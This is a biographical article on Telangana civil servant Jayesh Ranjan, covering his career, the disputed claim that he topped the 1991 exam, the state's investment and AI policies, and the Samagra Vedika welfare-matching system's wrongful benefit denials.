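# Jayesh Ranjan: IAS career and leadership of Telangana's IT department

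## Education, entry into the civil service and postings before 2014

Jayesh Ranjan is an Indian civil servant who ran the information technology department of Telangana, the southern state whose capital is Hyderabad, for about a decade until April 2025. He belongs to the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the country's senior generalist civil service. His department worked to attract technology companies, brought computing into government offices, and later took on the state's artificial intelligence policy. Ranjan kept the post for more than a year after the state's ruling party changed in December 2023. His career therefore helps show how an Indian state develops AI policy and how much a permanent official contributes to it. In October 2026, he applied to retire before his due date of the following September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jayesh Ranjan Likely to Opt for Voluntary Retirement*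 (2026).

Little of Ranjan's work in his first two decades of service involved computers. This is normal in the IAS, which moves officers between subjects and expects them to learn each one on the job.

### How the IAS works

The Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) selects entrants through the annual Civil Services Examination, which consists of a preliminary screening test, a longer written examination and an interview known as the Personality Test. *Civil Service (Main) Examination*, a government press release from the Press Information Bureau, reports that 301,585 people applied in 2002 and 157,486 took the preliminary test. Of these, 3,483 went on to the main examination and 750 to interview. The Commission recommended 286 for appointment, fewer than one applicant in a thousand. The same examination also fills the police service and a range of central government services, so only some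 of the 286 can have entered the IAS.

A new officer's batch is the year of entry, and it fixes seniority for life. The cadre is the state to which the central Department of Personnel and Training (DoPT) assigns the officer, usually for a whole career, though officers also go to Delhi or elsewhere on loan. DoPT's *Allocation of cadres to the candidates allocated to Indian Administrative Service* (2024), a letter to the UPSC, has an annexe with columns for each candidate's rank, category (the general pool or one of the groups with reserved places) and home state. Ranjan, who comes from Uttar Pradesh in the north, was assigned to Andhra Pradesh in the south. When Parliament's division of that state took effect in June 2014, he became an officer of the new state of Telangana.

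An IAS officer usually starts as a sub-collector, in charge of part of a district. Many then run a whole district as its Collector, or head a state agency, before moving to the state secretariat. The ranks there rise from Secretary to Principal Secretary, Special Chief Secretary and finally Chief Secretary, who heads the state's civil service. Sanjay Jaju, another officer of Ranjan's batch, became Chief Secretary in June 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Sanjay Jaju Appointed Telangana Chief Secretary*, 2026).

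A minister and a secretary head each department in the secretariat. The minister is an elected politician who decides policy and answers for it in the legislature. The secretary is a permanent official who advises the minister, turns decisions into government orders, supervises the staff and accounts for the money. In practice, a secretary who knows the subject also drafts much of what the minister approves. This makes it hard to credit any policy to one person, including the policies in Ranjan's later record.

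Governments can also move an officer at short notice. In October 2026 Telangana transferred 12 senior officers in a day, including Ranjan, according to IANS's *Telangana transfers 12 IAS officers including Jayesh Ranjan* (2026). Some officers move far more often than Ranjan, who spent a decade in one department. Indian Masterminds' *From Ordinary to Iconic*, an article on a news site about civil servants, reports that Raju Narayana Swamy of the Kerala cadre has had more than 32 transfers in about 34 years.

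### Education and choice of career

Ranjan was born on 25 September 1967, according to The Secretariat's *Bureautrack*, a directory of officials. He grew up in Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, as the only child of a doctor and a journalist. He attended Colvin Taluqdars' College, which was founded for the sons of the province's large landowners. He told The Hans India, a Hyderabad newspaper, in 2015 that his great-grandfather had been a warden there but could not send his own children, because the school admitted commoners only after the British left. Ranjan was top of his class until the seventh year, when an injury kept him at home for some months.

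Ranjan studied mathematics, statistics and psychology for his first degree at Lucknow University, where he won a gold medal. He won a second gold medal with a master's degree in psychology at Delhi University. He then went to the Indian Institute of Management in Calcutta, one of India's leading business schools, where his father had also studied.

Until then he was heading for a company job. He told The Hans India that an internship at ICICI, the financial group, convinced him that he did not want to join "the rat race". He would have liked to teach, but that required a doctorate and several more years, which left the civil service. A short profile in Hyderabad Stories also described the choice as a process of elimination. In *Count your blessings*, a 2022 Deccan Chronicle profile, he traced his wish to serve to his father's habit of looking after vulnerable people. The two versions do not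 conflict, but the earlier one is more specific and probably closer to how the decision felt at the time.

He prepared for the civil service examination while still at Calcutta, studying through the night and sleeping by day, which he could do because the institute was relaxed about attendance. Some of his second-year courses overlapped with the exam syllabus. He believed that an answer with a fresh angle would score higher than one that was merely correct, and he still advises candidates to attend coaching classes to learn what not to write. According to Deccan Chronicle, he attended no coaching classes himself and passed at the first attempt.

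Ranjan returned to education after joining the service. He holds a master's degree in public management from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy at the National University of Singapore. The Government of Telangana's *Special Chief Secretary*, his official profile on the IT department's website, also lists short courses in environmental policy analysis at Birmingham, lake remediation at the Tokyo institute of Japan's aid agency, globalisation and leadership at the London School of Economics, public policy at Harvard, and sustainability and corporate responsibility in Stockholm. The profile gives no dates for these courses and lists none on computing.

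### The claim to first place in the examination

The official profile also calls Ranjan "the All-India topper of his IAS batch of 1992", meaning that he came first nationally. First place makes a candidate an overnight celebrity, according to ThePrint's *Where are the UPSC toppers of the last 20 years*, and people still mention it decades later. The claim appears in nearly every account of Ranjan, but other sources give first place to other people.

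The best evidence that Ranjan topped the exam is his own statement to The Hans India, "I topped the exam". He added that many newspapers and magazines interviewed him at the time and that his remarks about coaching caused a stir. The other support is weaker than it looks. The sentence in the official profile appears word for word in a 2018 profile from ISB, the Indian School of Business in Hyderabad, and in another from the World Economic Forum, so the three are not independent sources, and the text probably came from Ranjan's office.

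On the other side are two unofficial lists of past winners, one from Indian Masterminds and one from a coaching school, in Vajiram & Ravi's *UPSC AIR-1 Toppers List from 1970-2025, Year-Wise AIR 1 Names*. Ranjan is on neither. The lists also disagree with each other:

| Year given | Indian Masterminds | Vajiram & Ravi |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Raju Narayana Swamy | Ram Niwas Jain |
| 1991 | Anurag Srivastava | Raju Narayana Swamy |
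| 1992 | Aniruddhe Mukherjee | Anurag Jain |
| 1993 | Srivatsa Krishna | Srivatsa Krishna |
| 1994 | Ashutosh Jindal | Vinay Shekhar Jha |
| 1995 | Iqbal Dhaliwal | Ashutosh Jindal |

Part of the confusion arises because the examination runs across two years and the batch is numbered by the later one. For the 2002 round, the written papers were in October and November and the interviews the following April. Ranjan's 1992 batch therefore sat the 1991 examination. Swamy belongs to the 1991 batch, so he was not competing with Ranjan for first place, even though a 2013 agency report in Business Standard also ranked Swamy first "in 1991". For Swamy and Jindal, the coaching school seems to have used the year of the result and Indian Masterminds the year of the examination.

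Once the years are lined up, one list puts Anurag Srivastava first in the 1992 batch instead of Ranjan, and the other puts Anurag Jain first. The shared first name suggests a mistake. The Secretariat confirms that Srivastava is a 1992 officer of the Uttar Pradesh cadre, and an Indian Masterminds article says he came first at his first attempt. But the same article says that Mukherjee and Krishna both entered the service in first place in 1993, which cannot be right. In *Telangana CS Race*, an article about candidates for Chief Secretary, Indian Masterminds instead names Ranjan as the all-India topper of 1992.

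No official result has been found to settle Ranjan's rank in the 1991 examination. DoPT's *Cadre Allocation* page has lists for the examinations of 1984 and 2005 to 2026, but not for 1991. Indian Masterminds places Ranjan above Vikas Raj, a fellow officer of the 1992 batch in Telangana, in seniority. This is consistent with a high rank, but it compares him with only one colleague.

"Topper of his batch" may once have meant something slightly different. The training academy at Mussoorie also ranks its recruits, and Swamy came first both there and in the examination. A different meaning would explain the profile's wording, but not Ranjan's own statement, which was about the examination.

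The claim that Ranjan came first is neither proven nor refuted. The lists that contradict it were compiled too carelessly to be strong evidence, and a false claim would be risky to repeat in newspapers that his batchmates read. If reporters did interview him as the winner, newspapers from 1992 should show it. Until someone finds those reports, it is accurate to say only that he came first according to himself and his government.

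### Postings, 1992 to 2014

Few dates are available for this part of his career. The official profile lists the length of most postings but not the years, so the chronology here is partly calculated from those lengths.

Like other new IAS officers, Ranjan spent his first two years in training, one at the academy in Mussoorie and one in Kadapa, a district in southern Andhra Pradesh. The second year is an apprenticeship in which the recruit works under the district's Collector and spends time in each of the offices below. He has said that he arrived in Hyderabad in 1993, which is consistent with starting at Mussoorie in 1992.

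His first post with real responsibility was as sub-collector at Nandyal, in the neighbouring district of Kurnool. A sub-collector runs a division of a district. He maintains land records and hears disputes over them, acts as a magistrate during unrest, helps conduct elections and takes charge during floods and droughts. The post gives an officer in his twenties a great deal of authority, and for most it is the first close look at how well government reaches villages.

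Ranjan then spent more than twelve years on rural work in various parts of the state. According to the Government of Telangana, this work covered tribal development, management of natural resources, poverty alleviation and related social programmes. In such jobs, the money and rules come from Hyderabad or Delhi, and the officer mainly has to find the people who qualify, get the benefit to them and prevent losses along the way. Ranjan told The Hans India that he showed villagers how to make proper use of government schemes and urged them to send their children to school.

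Neither the interview nor the official profile names the districts he worked in after Nandyal, any scheme, or the number of families reached or children enrolled. It is also unclear whether he ever served as a district Collector. The twelve years make up more than half of his career before 2014, but there is not enough public evidence to tell whether he was good at the work.

In 2002 the World Bank awarded Ranjan a visiting scholarship on social capital, and three years later he won a Gurukul Chevening Scholarship from the British government. Social capital, the trust and local ties that let people act together, was a natural subject for an official in poverty programmes. His official profile also lists consultancy for the World Bank, the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, a Mexican project called Sedatu, and two youth organisations, YES, Inc. in the United States and NMC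 in Italy. The assignments are undated, and some may belong to later years.

After his rural postings, Ranjan moved to Hyderabad, the state capital, and spent two to three years as Vice-Chairman, the working head, of the Hyderabad Urban Development Authority (HUDA). HUDA drew up the master plans that set land use in the city and its outskirts, approved layouts for new housing, developed land and looked after some of the lakes and parks. He probably started in about 2006, counting two years of training and twelve of rural work from 1992. That estimate could be off by a year or so because it leaves no time for his studies in Singapore. His term cannot have run past 2008, when the state merged HUDA into a larger metropolitan authority. The post was his first in Hyderabad, where technology companies were building campuses and land was one of the main things they wanted from the state.

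He was then Secretary for Tourism, again for two to three years, probably until about 2010 or 2011. It was his first post as the official head of a department under a minister. A tourism secretary promotes the state to visitors and hotel investors, oversees the state tourism company and decides which sites get money. The official profile lists the post under "Industrial Promotion", which fits because much of the work is promoting a place to outsiders. He later did this on a larger scale. No visitor numbers, investments or projects are on record as his doing, either at HUDA or in tourism.

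Indian Masterminds lists a 2010 National Award for e-Governance among Ranjan's honours. The central government gives these awards for projects that use information technology to improve public services, so the award, if correctly attributed, would be the earliest sign of his interest in digital government. But the claim is too doubtful to count as part of his record. The article does not identify the project, and no other account of Ranjan mentions the award. His official profile on the IT department's website includes both scholarships, a Swedish royal order from 2019 and an honorary doctorate from 2022, but not this award, which the department would be unlikely to omit. The award may have gone to an office where he was serving and later been credited to him, or the listing may be an error.

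After working in tourism, he became Commissioner of Industries. By 2015 he was managing director of the Telangana State Industrial Infrastructure Corporation (TSIIC), the company that prepares land for factories and offices.

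## Running the industries and IT departments, 2014 to 2023

K. Chandrashekar Rao became Telangana's first Chief Minister in June 2014, and his party, later renamed Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), governed until December 2023. Ranjan began this period in industrial posts. A profile for a chip-design conference lists the Commissioner's post and TSIIC as his last jobs before IT. The Commissioner handles applications from individual firms, and TSIIC provides them with plots of land.

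In January 2015, Ranjan promoted Hyderabad's biotechnology cluster in BioSpectrum's *What do the biotech state heads have to say?* (2015), saying it had more than 200 companies. Telangana was then eight months old, so nearly all of those companies must have arrived before it split from Andhra Pradesh. TSIIC expanded a great deal afterwards, and the Government of Telangana's *Industrial Growth Report 2014-2023* (2023) counts 109 new industrial parks on 35,581 acres. Ranjan ran TSIIC directly for only about the first year of that growth, since The Hindu names a different managing director in about October 2015.

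### The TS-iPASS approval law

A company that wants to build a factory needs permission from many offices, covering matters such as land, fire safety, power and pollution. Telangana tried to speed this up with a law that took the place of Andhra Pradesh's single-window act of 2002, so the idea of one counter for all permissions was older than the state. Under the Telangana Legislature's *Telangana State Industrial Project Approval and Self Certification System (TS-iPASS) Act* (2014), an application goes through these steps:

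1. The company sends one combined form and the fees to a single office, the nodal agency.
2. It attaches a self-certification, a signed promise to obey the relevant laws. Departments must accept the promise when they issue clearances, and the government can fine a company that breaks it. On TGSPDCL's *Common Application Form*, from one of the state's power companies, the promise has to be on stamp paper worth Rs 100.
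3. The nodal agency forwards the papers to the departments concerned within three working days.
4. A committee pursues the clearances. The district Collector chairs the one for smaller projects and the Industries Secretary the one for larger projects, and each has 30 days. For the biggest, called mega projects, a board under the Chief Secretary gives provisional approval within 15 days so that work can start.
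5. A department may ask the company for more information only once. Its time limit then starts again when the answer arrives.

The government can publish a list of clearances that count as approved if a department misses the time limit. A clearance not on the list stays pending, and a company with an automatic approval must still follow the underlying rules. This part of the Act does not cover clearances under national laws.

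Rules from mid-2015 also fine individual officials for delays. According to The Hindu, an official owes Rs 1,000 a day until he approves the project or gives a reason for rejecting or delaying it. Once the total passes Rs 25,000, the case goes to the Chief Secretary's board. The time limit is 15 days for projects above Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees) and 30 days for the rest.

In May 2018 Ranjan told Rahul Kamat, a trade journalist, that self-certification had cut the wait to start construction to one day, down from six to nine months. He also said that any project still undecided after 15 days was automatically approved on the 16th. That description is broader than the law, which allows 30 days for most projects and limits automatic approval to the listed clearances. It was more accurate for large investors, whom he most needed to persuade.

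His part in designing TS-iPASS is uncertain. The Act makes the Commissioner of Industries the convener of the state committee and the contact officer for mega projects. If Ranjan held that post in late 2014, he very probably had a say in the drafting, but his official profile does not mention this. Chandrashekar Rao launched the system in June 2015 and promised all permissions in 10 to 15 days, according to Full Hyderabad (2015). Arvind Kumar was Industries Secretary at the time, and Ranjan had already moved to IT. Ranjan was most clearly responsible for the law later, as Industries Secretary, when he chaired the state committee and could fine officials who missed deadlines.

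### Taking over the IT department

Ranjan appears to have become IT Secretary in the spring of 2015. Harpreet Singh held the post early that year, when Shrikanth G interviewed him about his priorities for the year in *Telangana Can Leapfrog in Many Areas Of Technology*. Ranjan was at TSIIC at the end of January. The earliest dated report of him as IT Secretary concerns 11 May 2015, when he signed an agreement with Google in California, according to The Hindu. A speaker profile for a Dubai forum, apparently from November 2023, credits him with more than eight and a half years in the job, which also fits a spring 2015 start. *Ten years on, Telangana's investment poster boy, Jayesh Ranjan, transitions to CMO* (Suares, 2025), an article on the news site NewsMeter, dates his tenure from the formation of the state, which is too early by most of a year.

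He therefore took over between about February and early May 2015. He held both jobs for a while, since Construction World's *IT Man*, written soon after the California trip, lists him with both the IT and TSIIC titles.

The dates of his promotions are less exact, because no transfer orders have come to light and journalists use ranks loosely. *Plan T* (Banerjee, 2016) still called him Secretary in September 2016. He was Principal Secretary by about June 2017, when The News Minute reported his remarks at the launch of free public Wi-Fi in Hyderabad. In its report on the launch, The Hindu called him IT and Industries Secretary, so he had probably added the industries portfolio by then. ISB's 2018 profile confirms that he held both. He was still Principal Secretary on 31 December 2024, according to *We are focusing on developing 10 'Pharma Villages' to decentralise pharma production* (Raju,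 2024). He was promoted to Special Chief Secretary within the next four months, before he left the department.

The second portfolio made him much more useful to investors, because a company could now discuss land, factory approvals and technology policy with one official. K. T. Rama Rao was the minister for both departments.

### The work of the IT department

The head of the department drafts IT policy, helps other departments put their services online, seeks investors, improves communications networks and arranges training for young people who want technology jobs. According to the conference profile, all of this work falls under the "overall vision" of the minister.

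The policies include ones for information and communication technology and innovation and, from 2020, a framework for AI. In a 2025 interview with Outlook Business, *Telangana IT Secretary Interview*, Ranjan claimed that they had "a very positive impact" on start-ups, but he gave no figures for any of them. He also said that some policies could do with updating.

At the Wi-Fi launch, Ranjan promised another 2,000 hotspots within two months, as part of a project with telecom companies costing about Rs 300 crore. A larger scheme, T-Fibre, aimed to run optical cable to all 9 million homes in the state, in ducts beside new drinking-water pipes to save on digging. Ranjan told Kamat that no other country would dare to attempt it at such a cost, and that everything was on track. The interview gives the state's investment as Rs 6 billion, or less than Rs 700 a home. That is too little for one of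 the world's costliest cable projects, so the figure is either a misprint or only part of the budget.

T-Hub, the state's start-up incubator, became the department's best-known project. An incubator gives new companies office space, mentors and introductions to customers and investors. T-Hub opened on 5 November 2015, according to The Hans India (2016). Startup India's *State report Telangana* lists the state's partners as private-sector leaders and three academic institutions (ISB, IIIT Hyderabad and the law university NALSAR). The first building had 70,000 square feet, a budget of Rs 40 crore and room for 200 start-ups, according to Telugu360.

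Ranjan helped launch T-Hub, but he probably did not originate it. Singh, his predecessor, had told the journalist Nirav Soni that start-ups were one of the department's four concerns, alongside investment, skills and digital government. By early August 2015, a few months after Ranjan arrived, the site was already taking shape. That month he and Rama Rao went to Mumbai to ask the industrialist Ratan Tata to open it (Business Standard, *Ratan Tata invited to inaugurate Telangana's T Hub*, 2015). Ranjan's post also made him the state's main contact with the national government on start-ups.

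By Ranjan's figures, T-Hub had worked with 835 start-ups by May 2018. Of these, 57 (about 7 per cent) had raised a total of $33.6 million, an average of roughly $590,000 each, which was respectable for young firms but not enough to build large ones. Telangana earned "Leader" status in the national government's 2018 ranking of states for start-ups. In the 2025 interview, however, nearly a decade after T-Hub opened, Ranjan acknowledged that Hyderabad still had few venture capital investors and that top-tier start-ups were operating elsewhere.

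### Investment promised and investment made

Ranjan signed the agreement for Google's Hyderabad campus in California, but the project fell far behind the announced schedule. Google planned to spend about Rs 1,000 crore on the campus, which would cover 2 million square feet and be its largest outside the United States. Construction was to start in the summer of 2016, and about 13,000 people were to work there from the summer of 2019.

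In January 2020 Rama Rao was still inviting Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to break ground (The News Minute, 2020). The opening date had passed before the pandemic began, so the pandemic cannot explain the original delay. Work did not start until about April 2022, according to The News Minute's *Google begins work on Hyderabad campus, largest outside its headquarters in US*. By then Google had about 7,000 employees in rented offices in the city and expected the campus to nearly double that number. The 13,000 in the 2015 announcement therefore looks more like Google's total planned staff than a count of new jobs.

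The same care is necessary with the state's totals. The Government of Telangana published all of the following figures in its 2023 industrial report, but they measure different things:

| Figure | Amount (Rs crore) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| TS-iPASS, 2014 to 2023 | 260,121 | 22,776 approved projects, leaving out those that failed to set up |
| TSIIC land allotments | 63,125 | Investment expected from 3,680 units with plots |
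| Life sciences since 2014 | 29,000 | Investment "grounded" |
| Davos, 2023 | 21,000 | Announcements around the World Economic Forum meeting |

The report describes a Rs 960 crore plant by the clothing maker Youngone as "grounded", although the company had only bought the land and had not started to build. Youngone accounts for 13,000 of the 43,370 jobs that the government expected from textile investment, or 30 per cent.

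The TS-iPASS job totals are even harder to accept as counts of actual jobs. They come to 1.76 million over nine years, including 600,000 from the 2018-19 approvals alone. Hyderabad's entire IT industry employed 371,774 people in 2014-15, according to Business Standard (2015). The 2,796 projects approved in 2018-19 can hardly have created more than one and a half times that many jobs, so the total must consist largely of jobs that applicants said they expected to create.

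IKEA is a better example of a promise kept. When Ranjan spoke to Kamat in May 2018, the Swedish furniture company was planning to open its first Indian store in Hyderabad by July, and the store opened that year. The Government of Telangana says the King of Sweden awarded Ranjan the Royal Order of the Polar Star in 2019 for promoting Swedish business in India, including the IKEA opening. In 2022 the University of Bolton in England gave him an honorary doctorate for promoting trade and investment between Britain and Telangana.

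Both honours suggest that people abroad credited Ranjan himself, and not only his minister, with helping their companies. The Swedish honour is stronger evidence of this because it refers to a store that customers can visit, while the state's version of the citation for the Bolton doctorate mentions no investment.

### Ranjan, Rama Rao and the question of credit

Rama Rao, widely known as KTR, is Chandrashekar Rao's son, so he could back his promises to investors with direct access to the Chief Minister, which no official could match. According to Business Insider India, he led the delegation to Google in May 2015, with Ranjan as a key member. The same American trip included a meeting with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and a visit to Amazon. Rama Rao and Ranjan were still working together eight years later, and Suares describes them as close.

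Rama Rao publicly presented himself as the head of the effort and thanked Ranjan by his title. In one of the department's annual reports, he wrote that its achievements were possible only because of "my team led by the Principal Secretary". In another, the Government of Telangana's *Telangana IT EC Department Annual Report 2021 22* (2022), he wrote that the team had "risen to my expectations". Ministers usually thank their officials in such forewords, but the wording fits other accounts, in which Rama Rao set the aims and Ranjan ran the organisation that pursued them. Rama Rao was setting the aims before Ranjan came; Singh told Shrikanth G that the minister had defined the priorities for 2015.

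Hyderabad's technology industry was already growing fast before Ranjan took over. In 2014-15, which ended at about the time he arrived, the city added nearly 50,000 IT jobs and exports rose by 15.7 per cent. Exports grew slightly more slowly in his first two full years, by 13.26 and then 13.85 per cent, according to department figures reported in The Hindu. The second rate was about four percentage points above the national average. Rama Rao had set a target of Rs 120,000 crore in exports by 2019, but in 2017 he gave the date as 2020.

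Ranjan and Rama Rao kept a strong industry growing faster than its rivals elsewhere in India. That was an achievement, since companies could have expanded in Bengaluru or Pune instead, but these figures do not support the idea that either man created Hyderabad's technology boom. Suares credits Ranjan with a record of bringing "massive investments" to the state, but gives no figure or list of projects that he secured. Ranjan's own contribution was probably greatest after companies announced investments, when he found land, chased approvals and answered their questions year after year. He stayed on after the BRS lost power, which suggests that his value did not depend on Rama Rao alone.

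## How AI policy came under his department, 2020 to 2025

AI came to Ranjan's department because the department already handled other new technologies. Telangana's 2016 policy on information and communication technology aimed to make the state a leader in several of them, and the department's Emerging Technologies Wing grew out of that goal, according to a Government of Telangana presentation. For each technology, the wing wrote a policy framework, set up a body to carry it out and encouraged other departments to use the technology. By December 2019 it was operating frameworks for blockchain and drones, Ranjan said in remarks carried by Cellit, a trade news site. The wing, which Rama Devi Lanka directed under Ranjan, took up AI next.

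### The Year of AI

In September 2019 Ranjan announced that Telangana would celebrate 2020 as its AI year, according to Business Standard's *2020- "Year of AI" for Telangana*. He promised hackathons and said government agencies would set problems and supply data for companies to run their algorithms on. The state had also signed up with NITI Aayog, the national government's policy think tank, which had written a national AI strategy. Ranjan later told IndiaAI, the national government's AI website, that a few events would not have been enough and the effort had to last.

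Rama Rao opened the Year of AI on 2 January 2020, and Ranjan signed an agreement the same day with the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Hyderabad that included AI courses for college students (IIT Hyderabad's *IIT-Hyderabad signs MoU with Telangana Govt*). The pandemic began soon afterwards, but Ranjan said in December that the department had completed everything it planned (Telangana Today's *‘Planned programmes under Year of AI completed’* (2020)).

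Sources differ on the size of the programme. Telangana Today's *AI adoption major focus for Telangana* (2021) reports that Ranjan spoke in May 2021 of more than 60 planned programmes. IndiaAI gives 74 planned events, while Telangana Today's *TS excels in AI with actionable policy* (2021), a report on the state's own review of the year, gives more than 120. The largest figure may include events that partners organised. All three figures measure activity, counting a webinar the same as a working product.

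### The AI framework and the Telangana AI Mission

The department published its AI framework in June 2020, after consulting companies, universities, start-ups and civil society. Telangana Today called it the first "actionable" AI policy of any Indian state. Ranjan said that it followed the lines of NITI Aayog's national strategy, and in 2024 he said that the national government's new AI mission was close to Telangana's framework. It had six parts:

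- **Data and computing.** The state planned a data exchange and set up two high-performance computing facilities, one at IIT Hyderabad and one at Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University (JNTU). Outside researchers could use the JNTU one.
- **Skills.** JNTU made a basic AI course compulsory for students in every branch. A separate scheme with Microsoft and Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, aimed to train 30,000 young people in the state by 2021.
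- **Research.** Intel (2020) announced an applied research centre called INAI, with the state, IIIT Hyderabad and the Public Health Foundation of India as partners. It works on health care and transport.
- **Adoption.** Departments would try out AI products and buy those that worked.
- **Responsible AI.** A "virtual" centre, set up with the World Economic Forum's Indian technology centre, would write guidelines on bias, privacy, accountability and safety, starting with farming and law enforcement.
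- **Funding.** The state proposed an investment fund for AI companies.

Sources tie the JNTU course to Ranjan himself more closely than any other measure. *Telangana is Walking the Talk in AI With 52 Use Cases* (Gupta, 2024) reports that he was the university's acting vice-chancellor when it introduced the requirement. He insisted that it was "not just a formality", since students had to attend classes and pass exams.

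The Telangana AI Mission (T-AIM), which the state set up with Nasscom, was responsible for carrying out the framework. A small team of specialists worked on all six parts. Nasscom brought company contacts that a government office would have taken years to build, but its members sell technology, so it was better suited to spreading AI than to deciding where the state should hold back. That second task was mainly the job of the responsible AI centre. Telangana Today's account describes what the centre would do but lists no finished guidelines.

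Ranjan told Gupta that by July 2024 the state had put 52 AI applications to use in 14 departments, and that a T-AIM programme called Revv Up had supported more than 150 start-ups. He contrasted this with governments that were "still developing familiarity with AI". One application, Mitra, screens young people for the risk of drug addiction. A parent or teacher who suspects a problem answers 39 questions, and the software estimates the risk and suggests what to do. Ranjan called the first results "very encouraging" but gave no error rate. The error rate matters more for Mitra than for most of the other applications, because a wrong prediction could label a child as a future addict.

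He was proudest of how the state bought such products. According to his website, KT Rama Rao promised in 2020 that the government would be the first customer for start-ups. Ranjan went further in 2024 and offered local firms a first work order "possibly without any process", with no bids or competition. This solves a problem for new companies, which rarely win government tenders that require past contracts. It also removes the usual protection against favouritism and poor value, and Ranjan did not say what replaced it.

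### The farming programme

Ranjan made his largest claims for AI about farming. In 2020 the state and the World Economic Forum's centre launched Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Innovation, or AI4AI. According to IndiaAI, staff from the centre worked with the IT department and the state agricultural university to pick uses for AI on farms and test whether they helped. The wider farm strategy aimed to raise incomes, save natural resources, reach landless farmers and give officials better information for designing schemes.

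Alongside it, the charity Wadhwani AI offered smartphone tools that identify bollworm, a cotton pest, and the university mentored 11 start-ups. Ranjan said in May 2021 that innovators had developed about 80 farm technologies, which the state had passed to the university for research.

In November 2023 he was confident that technology could more than double farmers' incomes, a goal he said successive national governments had failed to reach. According to his talk summary for ICTforAg 2023, a conference on farm technology, the state had tested some of the tools and was expanding those with good results. Neither the summary nor IndiaAI's accounts of the launch and early pilots give the number of farmers or any change in yield, cost or income, so they don't show that the tools could double incomes.

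### The 2024 strategy

The new Congress government replaced the 2020 framework with a larger plan. Government of Telangana's *AI-Powered Telangana*, which the department issued for a summit in Hyderabad in September 2024, covers the period to 2027. Its main numerical targets are these:

| Commitment | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Better public services through AI | 10 million residents | End of 2027 |
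| AI training for officials | 200,000 officials, at least 20 per cent more productive | End of 2025 |
| Specialised AI training | 500,000 professionals | 2027 |
| AI lessons in government senior secondary schools | About 5,000 institutions and 500,000 students | 2027 |
| Centres for labelling data | 50 centres and 10,000 jobs | None given |

The state also promised a data exchange called TGDeX, subsidised computing for start-ups, AI models in Telugu and a 200-acre "AI City" near Hyderabad. An advisory council working with the Chief Minister's Office would set the direction and the Emerging Technologies Wing would implement it, so Ranjan's department kept the work but would share control over its aims.

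The plan's approach to buying is more cautious than Ranjan's. A department would identify a problem, test early products, run a pilot, and then invite competing proposals before using a product widely. His no-bid first orders could fit into this process if they covered only the trial stage.

The strategy devotes little space to ethics. The council would promote responsible AI, the state would issue guidelines on fairness, and pupils would learn about bias and deepfakes. Departments would aim to hold standardised data on individual citizens, in line with India's data protection law. The strategy does not require independent audits of the government's AI systems or give residents a way to appeal against automated decisions.

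In his foreword, Ranjan presents AI as a way to improve services and cut costs while spreading the benefits to "every corner of our state". He mainly stresses local talent, regional data and tools that suit Telangana's language and culture, and wants residents to help develop AI as well as use it. He does not mention ethics or risk. He signed as Special Chief Secretary, the title that Gupta also used in July, so he had been promoted by September 2024, although a newspaper still gave his old rank that December.

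TGDeX is the clearest case of a promise kept. *Telangana's lessons for India's AI journey*, a favourable opinion article published by South First in June 2026, describes it as running. The article says that the state's skills academy had trained more than 230,000 students across all subjects in two years, but it still describes the 500,000 AI professionals as a commitment. It reports no progress on the labelling centres or the 20 per cent productivity gain, whose deadline had passed. The state of those promises in late 2026 is unclear.

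### Ranjan's public views on AI

Ranjan has been consistently optimistic about AI. In December 2019 he said AI and data analysis would create 800,000 jobs in India by 2021. A year later, at a discussion on automation and the future of work, he called the 2020s "the decade of AI" and said Covid-19 had sped up adoption, according to the Indian School of Business (2020).

He has mostly treated data as a resource that the state should put to use, both in September 2019, when he offered government data to companies, and in the 2024 foreword. He has said much less about ethics and regulation. In May 2021 he spoke at the Indian School of Business in a session titled "Creating a governance framework for AI", according to the school's programme. Telangana Today reported that he listed ethical standards for data as one part of the state's framework, then moved on to computing facilities and farm tools.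 The report mentions no proposal for a law or a regulator. He does not mention loss of human control over AI or catastrophic risk in any of these statements.

### Samagra Vedika

Samagra Vedika, the state's most disputed automated system, was several years older than the AI framework. Also called Samagram, it links government records about each person so that officials can check who qualifies for welfare. Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police. The state tried it on food rations the same year and extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation for Al Jazeera. The police commissioner later said the related police database had moved to the IT department, Deccan Herald reported.

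India has a national identity number, Aadhaar, but Samagra Vedika does not depend on it. The software has to work out from names and addresses whether two records belong to one person, a task known as entity resolution. The exact design is secret, but Amnesty International (2024) explains the usual steps:

1. The software cleans the records, discards pairs that plainly cannot match and groups those that might.
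2. It compares the remaining pairs and scores how alike they are. Telangana appears to use name and address, along with date of birth, phone number and father's name.
3. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as one person and joins their records into a profile.

Samagra Vedika then checks the profile against the rules of the welfare scheme. For example, a family cannot get a food security card if it owns a car, or if it lives in a city and earns more than 200,000 rupees a year. If a linked record shows that the family doesn't meet a rule, the software marks the family as ineligible. An official can overrule it but must give reasons and evidence.

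A low threshold for matching records catches more people who hide a car or a second house, but it also wrongly links more records that belong to different people. Amnesty argues that a government under pressure to show savings will tend to accept these false matches. Its evidence is indirect and comes from a presentation to the World Bank, in which the IT department began with the money saved and discussed false accusations much later.

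Bismillah Bee, a widow in a Hyderabad slum, lost her subsidised rice to such an error. The software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. She found the car's real owner and officials admitted the mistake, but they then refused her on income grounds. Maher Bee's family was also denied benefits because of a car it did not own, and polio had left her husband unable to drive.

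Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled without notice more than 1.86 million food cards. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations, and when the state's High Court declined to hear him, he went to the Supreme Court. In April 2022 its judges said the state should have been more careful, and ordered officials to check all the cancelled cards in person, The News Minute reported.

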